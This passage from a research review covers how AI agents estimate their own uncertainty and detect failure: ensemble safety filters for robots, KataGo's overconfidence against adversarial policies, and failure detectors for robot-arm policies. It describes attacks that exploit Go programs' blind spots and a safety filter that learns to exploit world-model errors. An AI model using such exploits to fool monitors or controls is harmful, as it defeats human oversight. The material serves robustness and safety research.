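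*Exactness at Inference* (2026) demonstrates the problem with the function 1/*r*². A group of ordinary networks learned it over one range of distances and then predicted it outside that range. Their predictions were badly wrong but differed little from one another. The paper calls this "consensus without competence". Networks of this type extend their predictions in a straight line beyond the training data, and these all did so in the same direction. Because the straight line comes from the networks' design, adding more of the same type would not have exposed the error.

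*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which studies networks that replace slow engineering simulations, concludes that engineers have to test whether the networks in a group respond differently to unfamiliar inputs. They often do. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar situations in reinforcement learning, cites evidence that models trained on the same experience tend to disagree more where data are sparse or the environment has changed, but it treats disagreement as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty rather than a complete alarm. Disagreement among its networks therefore gives a robot good reason to slow down, while agreement is a much weaker reason to speed up.

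### Safety filters that avoid unfamiliar predictions

Newer robots often plan with a world model, a forward model that compresses camera images into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how each action will change it. A latent safety filter uses these predictions to check every action from the robot's policy and replace dangerous ones. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows how such a filter can fail. A simulated car's world model had no training data from inside one of the areas the car was supposed to avoid. The model predicted that a car driving into that area would jump to a safe place, so the filter would have classified the manoeuvre as safe.

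Their own filter, UNISafe, treats an unreliable prediction as a failure in itself. A group of five or ten small networks predicts the next latent state, and each network also estimates how much chance affects the outcome. The filter measures their disagreement, *u*, with the usual subtraction of entropies, and then computes a safety margin:

margin = min(distance from known failure, *κ* × (*ε* − *u*))

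Here *ε* is the highest acceptable disagreement and *κ* is a scaling constant. The margin turns negative if the robot is in a known failure or if *u* exceeds *ε*. The filter also looks ahead, by giving each state a value:

value = min(margin now, value of the best reachable next state)

A negative value means that the robot will eventually fail or enter an unfamiliar situation whatever it does, even if nothing is wrong yet. The filter can therefore intervene while the robot can still avoid both.

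The researchers set the threshold *ε* using runs that they keep out of training. For a robot arm playing Jenga, they used 30 such runs. For each run, they found the level of disagreement that 90% of the steps stayed below. They then set the threshold to the 28th smallest of these 30 levels. This limits false alarms on runs like those in the training data, but doesn't guarantee how many unfamiliar situations the filter will catch. In one test with the simulated car, the filter recognised 95% of unsafe states with the calibrated threshold, but only 43% after the researchers raised the threshold by 0.3.

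In a simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Seo and colleagues tested each filter from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe, without separating out chance | 54% | 18% | 28% |

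The version in the bottom row, which mixed the two kinds of uncertainty, had slightly fewer failures than the standard one but did not finish more than a quarter of its runs.

In the Jenga test, the researchers used a real robot arm to replay the commands from 50 runs in which the tower had fallen. The tower fell again in 82% of the replays with a filter designed to avoid only known failures, and in 8% with UNISafe. The simpler filter did worse even though it had a more cautious setting. Because every replayed run had originally ended in a collapse, the test cannot show how often UNISafe would interrupt a player who was doing well.

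UNISafe helps most when training data are scarce. In another test with the simulated car, the researchers added runs with random steering to 1,000 expert runs that had stayed out of danger. With only 10 random runs, the simpler filter judged safety with 79% accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe states, compared with 93% for UNISafe. With 500 random runs, both reached 97%.

Seo and colleagues also tried penalizing uncertainty, which is closer to Kahn's approach. They trained a policy for the block task with a reward that fell as disagreement rose, and the policy failed in 63% of runs. Adding UNISafe cut this to 26%, though a third of the runs then went unfinished. The result shows that an agent can be penalized for uncertainty and still act unsafely, but it doesn't directly test the car's method, because the penalty applied during training and did not depend on speed.

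### Comparing predictions with what happened

UNISafe still depends on disagreement among its networks, so it can miss an error they all share. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a prediction can be wrong even when the filter classifies the situation as familiar.

*When World Models Lie* (2026) adds a comparator. Its filter compares the latent state that the world model predicted with the one it infers from the latest camera image. It uses these errors to work out a range of states the robot might really reach, and judges each action by the worst of them. Large errors widen the range and make the filter more cautious. This can expose a mistake that every network shares, because the filter checks predictions against camera images rather than against other networks' predictions. But the filter can measure an error only after it occurs, so if the first wrong prediction is about the glass door,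 the car hits the door before the filter can respond.

*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) keeps UNISafe's penalty for unfamiliar predictions and also trains the filter to handle prediction errors by adding plausible disturbances to the predicted next state. According to the paper, a filter trained inside a world model can learn to exploit the model's mistakes by choosing actions that the model wrongly predicts are safe.

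Neither method helps if the latent state omits the fact that distinguishes safe from unsafe. As *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) explains, a safe situation and an unsafe one can have the same latent state, and the filter then treats them the same way. If a loose block and a firm one have the same latent state, the filter must either forbid a safe pull on the firm block or allow a dangerous pull on the loose one.

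### When slowing or stopping is the wrong response

Slowing down suits Kahn's car because a slow crash does little harm. Halving the speed cuts a collision's energy to a quarter, so the car can make the same mistake and recover from it. Many other mistakes, such as a program deleting the wrong files, do the same damage at any speed, although a pause gives someone the chance to intervene.

Stopping is safe only if the robot can remain where it is. A car that stops on a railway crossing is in more danger than one that keeps going, and a quadrotor that switches off its motors falls. When a proposed action looks unsafe, UNISafe's filter therefore first substitutes the action that should best keep the robot safe and in familiar situations. In an extended version, the robot halts and asks a person for help only when its predictions about the substitute action are also too uncertain. In demonstrations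 with the Jenga arm, the robot continued when the researchers changed the colour of the target block, but halted when the scene looked very different from its training images.

Whether a robot should look again before acting depends on how serious a mistake would be. Suppose an action has a 5% chance of going wrong, and a one-second look would always reveal the problem. If a mistake takes 10 seconds to undo, skipping the look loses half a second on average, so the robot should act. If a mistake takes an hour to repair, the average loss is three minutes, so the robot should look. If a mistake is permanent, almost any look is worthwhile.

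In *Risk-Aware Decision Policies for Agents Under Noisy Perception*, Szczecina (2026) simulated agents that searched for food among motionless predators and sometimes mistook one for the other. "Blind" agents acted on their best guess, "skeptical" agents acted only if they were at least 65% confident, and "verify" agents used energy to take a second look when they were less confident than that. Blind agents survived for about 650 of the 750 time steps when their labels were wrong 20% of the time, but only about 200 when the labels were no better than chance. Verify agents lived longest overall, although more of them starved as errors increased.

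In Szczecina's simulation, a second look is always more accurate than the first, but in a real robot it may not be. If all the robot's networks classify a glass door as open space, they will probably make the same error on another image from the same camera, so the robot needs a different kind of evidence, such as touch or sonar.

Researchers seldom test whether robots make such checks. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate computers or robots, lists irreversibility among five physical constraints that make robots harder to design than software agents. Of the 64 benchmarks in the survey, only five explicitly assess whether an agent can anticipate the effects of its actions, and only three explicitly assess whether it can verify the outcome.

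### Tests borrowed from animal psychology

Kahn's car and UNISafe respond to uncertainty because their designers built them to. An agent might also learn to do this without a special mechanism, just by being rewarded for good decisions. *Using Tools From Animal Psychology to Measure Metacognition in Artificial Intelligence* (Voudouris, Voudouris and Cheke, 2025) looked for this ability with a test that psychologists have long used on animals.

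Researchers asked deep reinforcement-learning agents and vision language models, which process both images and text, to tell two stimuli apart. The systems were rewarded for correct answers and punished for wrong ones, but they could also decline to answer. The researchers measured whether the systems declined more often as the stimuli became more alike. If, hypothetically, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 3 and declining scored 0, an agent should answer only when its chance of being right was above 75%. The study found "some limited evidence" that the systems monitored their own uncertainty when making risky decisions.

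A simpler possible explanation is that an agent learns to press "decline" when stimuli are very similar, just as it learns which button to press for other stimuli. It would then be responding to the picture rather than to its own uncertainty. Animal researchers have the same dispute. Beran (2019) argues that associative learning and outside cues cannot explain all the animal findings, but accepts that important challenges remain.

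The opposite error is also possible. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, recall early studies that concluded dogs could not keep track of hidden objects. Later work found that the container used to move the reward had distracted the dogs. Similarly, an agent that rarely declines may be unable to monitor its uncertainty, or it may never have learned what declining does.

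An experiment could separate these explanations by changing the stakes while keeping the pictures the same. An agent with a fixed rule about similar pictures would decline as often as before, while one that weighs its uncertainty against the risk should decline more often when errors have worse consequences. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) proposes measuring this kind of adjustment with signal detection theory, which separates how well a system can tell two cases apart from how much evidence it requires before choosing.

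## Go programs that were confident while losing

The networks in Kahn's car predict whether a crash will happen within two seconds. A Go program estimates its chance of winning the whole game and updates that estimate at every move. This is an explicit estimate of the program's own efficacy, and every game ends with a result to check it against.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points and compete to surround territory. A player captures a connected group of stones by filling all of its "liberties", the empty points next to it. Capturing one large group can decide a game.

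### The value network and the search

A value network estimates the probability that a given player will win from a board position. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, has a single network with a "value head" that makes this estimate and a "policy head" that gives each possible next move a probability. KataGo learns by playing against itself, which trains the value head to predict the results of these games and the policy head to predict the moves that a search rated highly.

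The search refines the network's first impression. As *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describes, it grows a tree of possible continuations:

1. The search starts at the current position and follows promising moves for both players until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. The value head scores the new position.
3. The search averages that score into the estimate of every position along the path.

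Each repetition adds one "visit". The value head might give a move a 70% chance of winning, until the search finds a strong reply that cuts the chance to 20%. If six of the first ten visits go to that reply, the average is 40%. The search favours the reply because it is good for the opponent, so after 100 visits, 90 have gone to the reply and the average is 25%. This correction depends on the value head giving a low estimate once the reply is on the board.

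KataGo's value head learns from self-play, so it forecasts how a game would end if KataGo played both sides. It has no separate forecast for an unusual opponent.

### AlphaGo's late alarm

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and won the first three. In game 4, Lee's move 78 surprised the commentators. According to Demis Hassabis, who led the AlphaGo team, AlphaGo made a mistake at move 79, when its value network estimated its chance of winning at around 70%. The estimate "dived" only at move 87, after AlphaGo had made three more moves (NPR, 2016). AlphaGo eventually resigned.

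The delay is a more serious fault than the 70% estimate itself, since a program with a 70% chance of winning can still lose. By Hassabis's account, the game turned at move 79, but the program's estimate did not drop until move 87.

### Opponents trained to beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained programs, called "adversaries", solely to beat KataGo. Each adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network about any position but had no access to the network's weights.

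The first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It led KataGo, playing without search, to pass while behind on points. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, its value head put its chance of winning above 99.5% in every game, so an alarm set to trigger below that level would never have gone off. KataGo also predicted that it would win by about 135 points on average, when it was one move away from losing by about 86.

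The adversary's own value head predicted that the adversary would win 98.6% of the games, and it won 98.8%. The positions therefore contained enough information for an accurate forecast, but KataGo's network had not learned to use it. Wang and colleagues suspect that these games were too different from the ones KataGo had played against itself.

A hand-written rule against premature passing stopped this attack, so the researchers trained a second adversary against the patched program. This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, where KataGo is much stronger than any human. But human amateurs beat the adversary, and a public Go server ranked it at about novice level.

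In one typical game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. The adversary then built a small group that looked doomed, and KataGo surrounded it with a closed loop of stones. Over more than 100 moves, the adversary surrounded the loop from outside. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the loop with a move that, according to Wang and colleagues, someone who had played for a few months might find. It played elsewhere, lost the loop, and lost the game as a result.

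KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of such a game and then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. While the loop could still escape, KataGo had a winning position, but the estimate didn't account for how KataGo would go on to play. Once the loop could no longer escape, the estimate was wrong about the position too.

The second error lasted long enough to make the alarm useless, because the alarm came one move before the capture, when it was generally too late for KataGo to win. Wang and colleagues sampled 25 lost games at each of two levels of search and found the last move at which KataGo could still have won. On average, this came 6.4 moves before the capture at the lower level and 8.4 moves before it at ten million visits.

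### Why a loop confuses the network

David Wu, who created KataGo, proposed an explanation in the comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer passed information only between neighbouring points. A simple way to count a group's liberties is for each stone to add its own to the total from one side and pass the sum on. This works for a chain with two ends. In a loop, the running total can come round again and include the same liberties two or three times, so a group about to be captured appears safe.

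Wu was over 70% confident in the general idea. In many of the misjudged positions, the error disappears if the board is edited to break the loop while the rest of the fight is left intact. Wu also tried such positions on three other Go programs, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and all three badly misjudged them. A second opinion from another program would therefore have been little help, as with the agreement among the robot car's networks in front of a glass door.

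### The cost of a confident mistake

Log loss is the surprise score from the lamp example with a natural logarithm in place of log₂, or −ln(*p*).

| Forecast of a win | Log loss if the program wins | Log loss if the program loses |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 99.5% | 0.005 | 5.30 |

A wrong forecast made with 99% confidence therefore has more than six times the log loss of a 50% forecast. Wang and colleagues plotted KataGo's average log loss throughout its games at 4,096 visits. In games that the adversary won, the loss was higher than in self-play for most of the game and came close to the self-play level only 40 to 50 moves before the end. This late improvement was not a useful warning, because KataGo's estimate had already switched to predicting defeat.

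A high log loss in lost games does not by itself prove overconfidence, since even a perfectly calibrated program has a log loss of 4.61 in the one game out of a hundred that it loses after a 99% forecast. The evidence that KataGo was overconfident is how often its log loss was high. If it had forecast a 99% chance of winning at some point in each of the 1,000 games, its average log loss would have been 4.48, compared with 0.06 for a program that was right 99% of the time.

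In some games, the program's estimate of its chance of winning swung wildly before it settled on a loss. A monitor that tracked these swings might have caught some of the errors, but Wang and colleagues did not report how often the swings came early enough to save the group.

### Why more search did not cure the error

The adversary's win rate fell slowly as KataGo searched more. The adversary won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits per move, and 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million. At ten million visits, a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

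Extra visits use the same network. If the value head scores the loop as safe, each visit that stops short of the capture adds another high score to the average. The policy head also steers the search away from moves that would rescue a group it treats as safe. Once the search reaches the capture, it concentrates on that line and the average drops quickly, which would explain the sudden collapses.

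Wang and colleagues gave KataGo more search on ten positions in which it had missed its last chance to win at 1,600 visits. It found a winning move in two of them at 5,000 visits and in eight at 500,000. These positions came from games against an early version of the adversary. The final version had trained against deeper search and set traps that took longer to close. Even with a billion visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all five positions tested from that version's wins against KataGo at a million visits.

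### KataGo's estimate of its own error

KataGo's networks can also predict their own short-term error, roughly how far the current win estimate will be from the estimates a few moves later. The search can then give less weight to positions where the predicted error is high. A rise in predicted error in the loop positions would have been a useful warning, even while the win estimate stood at 99%.

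It is not known whether the error estimate rose. The analysis by Wang and colleagues concerns the win estimate, which can be high whether the error estimate is high or low. There is some reason to expect a low error estimate, because it is also trained on self-play, where large loops are rare. If both sides misjudge a loop in the same way, the win estimate barely changes over the next few moves, so training records a small error. KataGo is publicly available, so this would be simple to test by comparing the error estimate at the last point where KataGo could have saved each lost game with its value in ordinary positions.

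### Repairs up to 2026

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions that contained such loops. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games against the new network at 1,600 visits. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing a loop.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this repair and two others. One put KataGo through nine rounds of training against an adversary that also kept learning. The other replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, a design in which distant points on the board can exchange information directly. The researchers then trained new adversaries against each repaired program.

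| Repaired program | Attack | Program's visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop positions in training, December 2023 | Loop | 4,096 | 65% |
| Loop positions in training, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Loop positions in training, May 2024 | Loop | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Loop | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Loop | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the same research, reports that the first adversary in the table won 27% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits. Another adversary beat the version of KataGo that had nine rounds of training in 81% of games at 512 visits, but in 4% at 4,096. Each repair worked well against the attacks used in training but much less well against new variants that a human would find about as easy to handle.

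The "gift" attack exposed a second blind spot. KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating an earlier board position then stops it from recapturing. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, Wu reported that changing the repetition rule did not change the network's predictions in these positions, although the rule decides who wins. His best guess is that the rule matters so rarely that the network did not learn when it applies.

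The transformer's defeats show that convolution alone does not cause the weakness. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, in which a program trains only against an opponent that plays the same way and may never have to learn about the positions that defeat it.

KataGo itself adopted transformer networks in 2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, claims that the new networks misread complicated fights less often. That does not show that they can resist an adversary trained against them, and the earlier transformer gives reason to doubt that they can.

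### Do these positions matter in ordinary play?

An adversary searched for these positions, so its win rate doesn't measure how often KataGo is overconfident in ordinary games. Wu estimates that large loops in real danger arise naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. An error of 98 percentage points in one game out of 1,000 would add only about 0.1 percentage points to KataGo's average calibration gap.

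The errors are milder in ordinary play. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap in his favour. *Humans strike back* (Korea Times, 2026) reports that computer analysis gave Shin a 99% chance of winning at the start of the third game and never less than 95% after that, and he won. *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that his estimated chance in the first game briefly passed 99% before he made a critical error and lost. Like KataGo's estimate before move 189, that figure may have been accurate for the position but not for how the player would continue. Three games are too few to measure calibration.

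KataGo also makes mistakes when no adversary is trying to cause them. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) tested it on endgame puzzles with exact solutions, and it scored 90.8% on one set. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) describes a new edition of KataGo's analysis of openings on a 9x9 board. Most lines rated as draws kept that rating, but some evaluations changed widely. Many of these changes were in moves that KataGo had previously rated close to even, where it had not been confident.

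The objection is therefore correct about how often the estimate fails, but the estimate still gives no warning when it does. The failures also stop being rare once someone knows about them. A Go expert on Wang's team studied the adversary's games and then beat a KataGo-based program in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, which would normally make the program almost certain to win.

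An agent can also make such errors without an opponent, because choosing the action with the highest estimate favours actions that the agent overrates. Suppose 20 moves each have a true 60% chance of winning, and the agent's estimates are off by up to 10 points in either direction. The move with the highest estimate will usually appear to have a nearly 70% chance.

Results against one early KataGo network suggest a way to limit the damage. Partway through its training, the second adversary was doing well against two later networks playing without search, but was winning less often against this weaker one. Wang and colleagues think that the early network also failed to detect the trap. It played more defensive moves when it was far ahead, and some of them happened to save the group. A program with a large lead gives up little by playing defensively, and doing so can protect it from dangers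 that its win estimate does not reflect.

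## Robot arms whose internal features reveal failure

KataGo's network has an output that forecasts the result of the game. The policies that control many modern robot arms have no such output, but signs of failure often appear in the intermediate numbers they compute to produce a movement. A small added network can use those numbers to warn of failure.

These policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take in camera images, the robot's current position and an instruction such as "put the cup on the plate", and output the arm's next few movements. The arm carries out some of them, then the VLA takes in new images and plans again. VLAs start from models trained on images and text, then learn from robot demonstrations. According to *SAFE* (2025), which introduces a failure detector of the same name, VLAs succeed in 80–90% of runs on tasks from their training but in only 30–60%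 on new ones.

### A failure score from the last layer

A VLA processes its inputs in many layers, and each layer produces long lists of numbers called features. SAFE uses the features from the last layer, which the VLA then converts into movements.

1. Researchers run the VLA on several tasks and label each run as a success or a failure. Nobody marks the moment when a failure began.
2. A small network learns to convert the features at each step into a failure score. Training pushes the score up at every step of a failed run and down at every step of a successful one.
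3. During a new run, the network updates the score each time the VLA plans. If the score crosses a threshold, an alarm goes off.

The VLA does not change. The detector typically trains in less than a minute and adds less than a millisecond to each step. It can be an LSTM, which keeps a memory of earlier steps, or an MLP, which scores each step between 0 and 1 and keeps a running total.

Labelling whole runs takes little effort but is imprecise. A robot that drops a pot halfway through a run may have done nothing wrong until then, but its early steps still count as failures in training.

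### The dropped pot and the "failure zone"

Before building the detector, the researchers mapped the features of one VLA, π₀-FAST, as it attempted ten household tasks in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark. They used t-SNE, which places similar lists of numbers close together on a flat map, and gave it no information about which runs had failed. When the VLA was failing, its features gathered in one region of the map, whatever the task. *SAFE* calls this region the "failure zone".

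In one run, the features stayed outside the zone while the task was going well and entered it after the robot dropped a pot. In a successful run, the features never entered the zone.

The zone partly reflects how this model fails. Its planned movements become unstable, and the arm drifts into odd positions outside the camera's view that look much the same in every task. Another VLA, OpenVLA, tends to freeze or shake instead, and its failures formed many small clusters. On a real robot arm, the map did not clearly separate successes from failures. A shared failure zone therefore appears in some models in simulation but is not a general feature of VLAs, although a detector can still find differences that a two-dimensional map does not show.

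### Comparing the signals

The researchers compared SAFE with other signals by AUROC, which here is the chance that a failed run gets a higher failure score than a successful one. The main alternatives were:

- Token uncertainty. Some VLAs produce movements as a series of tokens, as a language model produces words, and give each token a probability. Low probabilities or high entropy count as signs of failure.
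- Action consistency. At each step, a VLA plans several movements ahead, so consecutive plans overlap. A method called STAC samples many plans at each step and measures how much the overlapping parts disagree.
- Feature distance. This method stores the features from past runs and checks whether the current ones are closer to those of failures or successes.

Token uncertainty can be measured only on models that output tokens, and STAC works only on models that plan more than one movement at a time. The last column below therefore gives the average for the MLP version of SAFE on the same benchmarks as each alternative.

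| Signal | Average AUROC on unseen tasks | Benchmarks | SAFE on the same benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token uncertainty (four variants) | 0.54–0.62 | 2 | 0.77 |
| STAC | 0.65 | 3 | 0.80 |
| STAC with one plan per step | 0.74 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Best feature distance | 0.74 | 4 | 0.78 |
| SAFE | 0.78 | 4 | 0.78 |

Token uncertainty was little better than chance at detecting failure. A vision-language-action model (VLA) can assign high probability to its next movement while failing at its task, just as an observer can confidently predict what a lamp will do when nobody controls it.

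The distance method uses the same features as SAFE without training a network, and it reaches 0.74. Most of the improvement over token uncertainty therefore comes from using the model's internal features, and the trained network adds only about 4 points on average. Most of that advantage comes from one benchmark, where results varied widely with the choice of unseen task, and the distance method did better than the MLP on π₀-FAST (0.85 against 0.80).

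STAC's average also combines very different scores. It scored 0.85 on π₀-FAST, the best of any method on that model, but only 0.48 on a related model, π₀. The researchers sampled ten plans per step, whereas STAC's original design uses 256, so the test may understate its performance.

LIBERO stops a run as soon as the robot succeeds but lets a failing run continue to the time limit, so a detector that only counted steps would have scored perfectly. To remove this misleading clue, the researchers compared all runs of a task at the step where the shortest one ended.

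### Real robots and early alarms

The researchers recorded 30 successful and 30 failed runs of a real Franka robot arm on each of 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or unfolding a cloth. SAFE's AUROC was 0.87 on tasks it had trained on but only 0.64 on unseen ones. No other method did better on the unseen tasks, and the best distance measure reached 0.60. The researchers suggest that these tasks were more varied than the simulated ones, so their failures had less in common.

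To judge how early the alarms came, the researchers watched videos of the failed runs and marked when a person should have taken over. In simulation, SAFE often raised the alarm before that point. With π₀-FAST on LIBERO, it flagged 40% of the failures after the first step. In two examples from the real arm, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or after an object had slipped from the gripper.

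An alarm at the first step cannot be a response to lost control, because the arm has hardly moved. The detector is probably responding to a task or starting position in which this VLA tends to fail. The alarm for the slipping object is better evidence that the features reflect a failure as it happens.

### Setting the alarm with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a method for choosing an alarm threshold from past successful runs. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, use a simple version. They take the highest failure score from each of *N* successful runs, sort these scores, and set the threshold at the *k*-th smallest, where

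*k* = ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉

Here *α* is the rate of false alarms that the designer will accept, and the brackets mean rounding up.

Suppose there are 19 successful runs and the designer accepts a rate of 10%. Then *k* = 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the second-highest score. If the two highest scores are 0.46 and 0.58, the threshold is 0.46. A twentieth successful run under the same conditions is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 20. It crosses the threshold only if its score is the highest or second-highest, which has a 2 in 20 chance, or 10%. The Jenga arm's threshold, the 28th smallest of 30 levels, fits the same formula.

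The guarantee holds on average over all the sets of runs the designer might have collected, so one unlucky set of 19 can produce a threshold with a higher rate of false alarms. With fewer than nine runs, *k* would be larger than *N*, and the formula would give no threshold.

SAFE uses a threshold that changes during the run. The MLP's score is a running total that can only grow, so a score that is normal late in a run would suggest failure near the start. At each step, the threshold is the average score of past successful runs plus a margin. A new successful run under the same conditions should stay below the threshold throughout with probability at least 1 − *α*.

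The method does not guarantee that the alarm will catch failures, because the calculation uses no failed runs. Even a detector that produced random numbers would have the same guaranteed false-alarm rate. If failures score no higher than successes, an alarm with a 10% false-alarm rate catches only about 10% of failures.

The bound can also fail in new conditions. If different lighting raised the score of every successful run in the example by 0.15, five of the 19 would cross the threshold, a false-alarm rate of 26%. *SAFE* reports this kind of problem with thresholds set on familiar tasks and applied to unseen ones. The false-alarm rate stayed close to the chosen level on two of five benchmarks and exceeded it on the other three.

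### Learning from successes alone

SAFE has to train on failed runs, which take time to collect and can damage equipment. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, a detector that learns only from successful runs and treats unfamiliar situations as a warning.

Its most consistent score comes from a network trained to turn observations from successful demonstrations into random noise with a known, bell-shaped distribution. The failure score is the squared distance from the centre of that distribution, which tends to be larger for unfamiliar observations.

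Xu and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures that trigger an alarm and the share of successes that do not. Guessing gives 50%. FAIL-Detect reached about 76% in simulation and 74% on a real two-armed robot that folded towels and wiped up spills. Both figures are averages across settings, using the best of several scores in each, so a designer who has to choose one score in advance should expect lower accuracy.

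They also timed STAC with its full 256 plans per step. It took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with 0.04 seconds or less for FAIL-Detect's score. In nearly all the tests, STAC detected failures only after a typical successful run would have finished.

FAIL-Detect's thresholds worked poorly on the real robot when conditions changed. In one test, the towel started crumpled, with an unfamiliar blue spatula beside it. With thresholds set under ordinary conditions, most scores became less accurate, and some raised the alarm on nearly every run, including successful ones. Resetting the thresholds using successful runs in the new conditions helped. Xu and colleagues note that these successful runs were often slow or jerky, so some of the "false" alarms may have detected poor performance.

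Unfamiliarity is a weak sign of failure for a VLA in particular, because VLAs are meant to do new tasks. Even after SAFE adapted FAIL-Detect's score to learn from failures too, the score's AUROC on unseen tasks was 0.71 in simulation but only 0.52 on the real arm.

Within a single task, unfamiliarity can be a very good signal of failure. Lee and Har trained a VLA to put a green cup in a box, then tested it with a black one. The best detector used random network distillation, in which one network is trained on familiar data to match the outputs of a second, randomly generated network. It matches them less well on new data, so a larger error indicates a less familiar input. This detector reached an AUROC of 0.95 over 50 runs.

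### Estimating what the policy does not know

The robot car in Kahn's experiments measured epistemic uncertainty by comparing five separately trained networks. Training several VLAs is expensive because they are so large, but two methods from 2026 estimate this uncertainty from a single VLA.

Lee and Har make small random changes to some of the model's weights and check whether the planned movements change. They run the original and four altered copies on the same images, but only the original controls the arm. Suppose the five plans move the gripper by 10, 10, 11, 10 and 9 millimetres. Their variance is 0.4. If the plans are 10, 2, 18, 4 and 16 millimetres, the average is still 10 but the variance is 40. Training has constrained the planned movement much less in the second situation, so the failure score is higher.

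The copies all start from the same random noise, so they differ only in their weights. The more common approach keeps the weights fixed and samples several plans with different noise. Those plans may differ simply because there are several good ways to pick up a cup. In 6,000 simulated runs with changed positions, scenes or objects, Lee and Har's method had an average AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.81 for sampling. In one of these runs, the robot put a bowl where the plate had been during training instead of where the plate was now, and the score crossed the threshold before the mistake.

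On the real arm with the black cup, the method reached an AUROC of 0.86, better than sampling but behind random network distillation. It also needed careful tuning, because the best size for the random changes was 0.6 in simulation but 0.1 on the real arm, where 0.3 lowered the AUROC to 0.40, worse than guessing. Lee and Har chose the size from 30 practice runs, ten of which were failures, so the method needs some failure data even though it trains no detector. They did not compare it with SAFE, and the two sets of results come from different models and tests.

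Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, compare the current features directly with those from the training demonstrations. In the simplest case, with one demonstrated situation and no allowance for noise, their uncertainty score is

uncertainty = 1 − exp(−*d*² / *ℓ*²)

where *d* is the distance to the demonstrated situation and *ℓ* sets how quickly similarity fades. The score is 0 at the demonstration itself, 0.63 at a distance of *ℓ*, and 0.98 at twice that distance. With many demonstrations, the calculation combines all their distances. It performed about as well as disagreement between two separately trained policies and was up to 50 times faster.

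Keller and colleagues also found that a score can do well on the usual LIBERO tests mainly by identifying which tasks the training covered well. Chance differences between runs make it hard to tell whether a score can also rank situations within one task. Their method can at least help locate a problem, because separate scores for the camera images, the instruction and the robot's position show which is unfamiliar.

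### Finding the moment of failure

SAFE labels every step of a failed run as a failure. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same whole-run labels but trains its detector to locate the failure within the run. The training aims to make the highest score in a failed run exceed the highest score in a successful one. It also aims to make scores within a failed run higher after their sharpest rise than before it. A detector can meet both aims while still giving low scores to the steps before anything went wrong.

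On unseen tasks, this raised balanced accuracy compared with the better version of SAFE, from 78% to 83% with OpenVLA and from 80% to 89% with π₀. On a real robot arm, it rose from 80% to 91% in tasks with cubes and from 88% to 97% in kitchen tasks. SAFE did slightly better on the cube tasks that both detectors had seen in training.

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) mark when each failure began. They train their detector on the steps before that moment, reasoning that later steps show a run that has already failed rather than one about to fail. They count a detection as early only if the alarm comes at or before the marked moment. This measures the detection of lost control much more directly than a score for the whole run does, although a detector can still get credit for recognising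 at the outset that a task is hard.

The alarm threshold has to meet two limits, one on false alarms and one on failures that the alarm misses or catches too late. Calibrating for the second limit requires failed runs. Lowering the threshold catches more failures but also causes more false alarms, so sometimes no threshold meets both limits. When the method did find one, both limits held in every repetition on familiar tasks. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm limit was no longer guaranteed, but it held in 40–86% of repetitions, compared with 0–21% for other detectors.

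### Preparing the detector for new conditions

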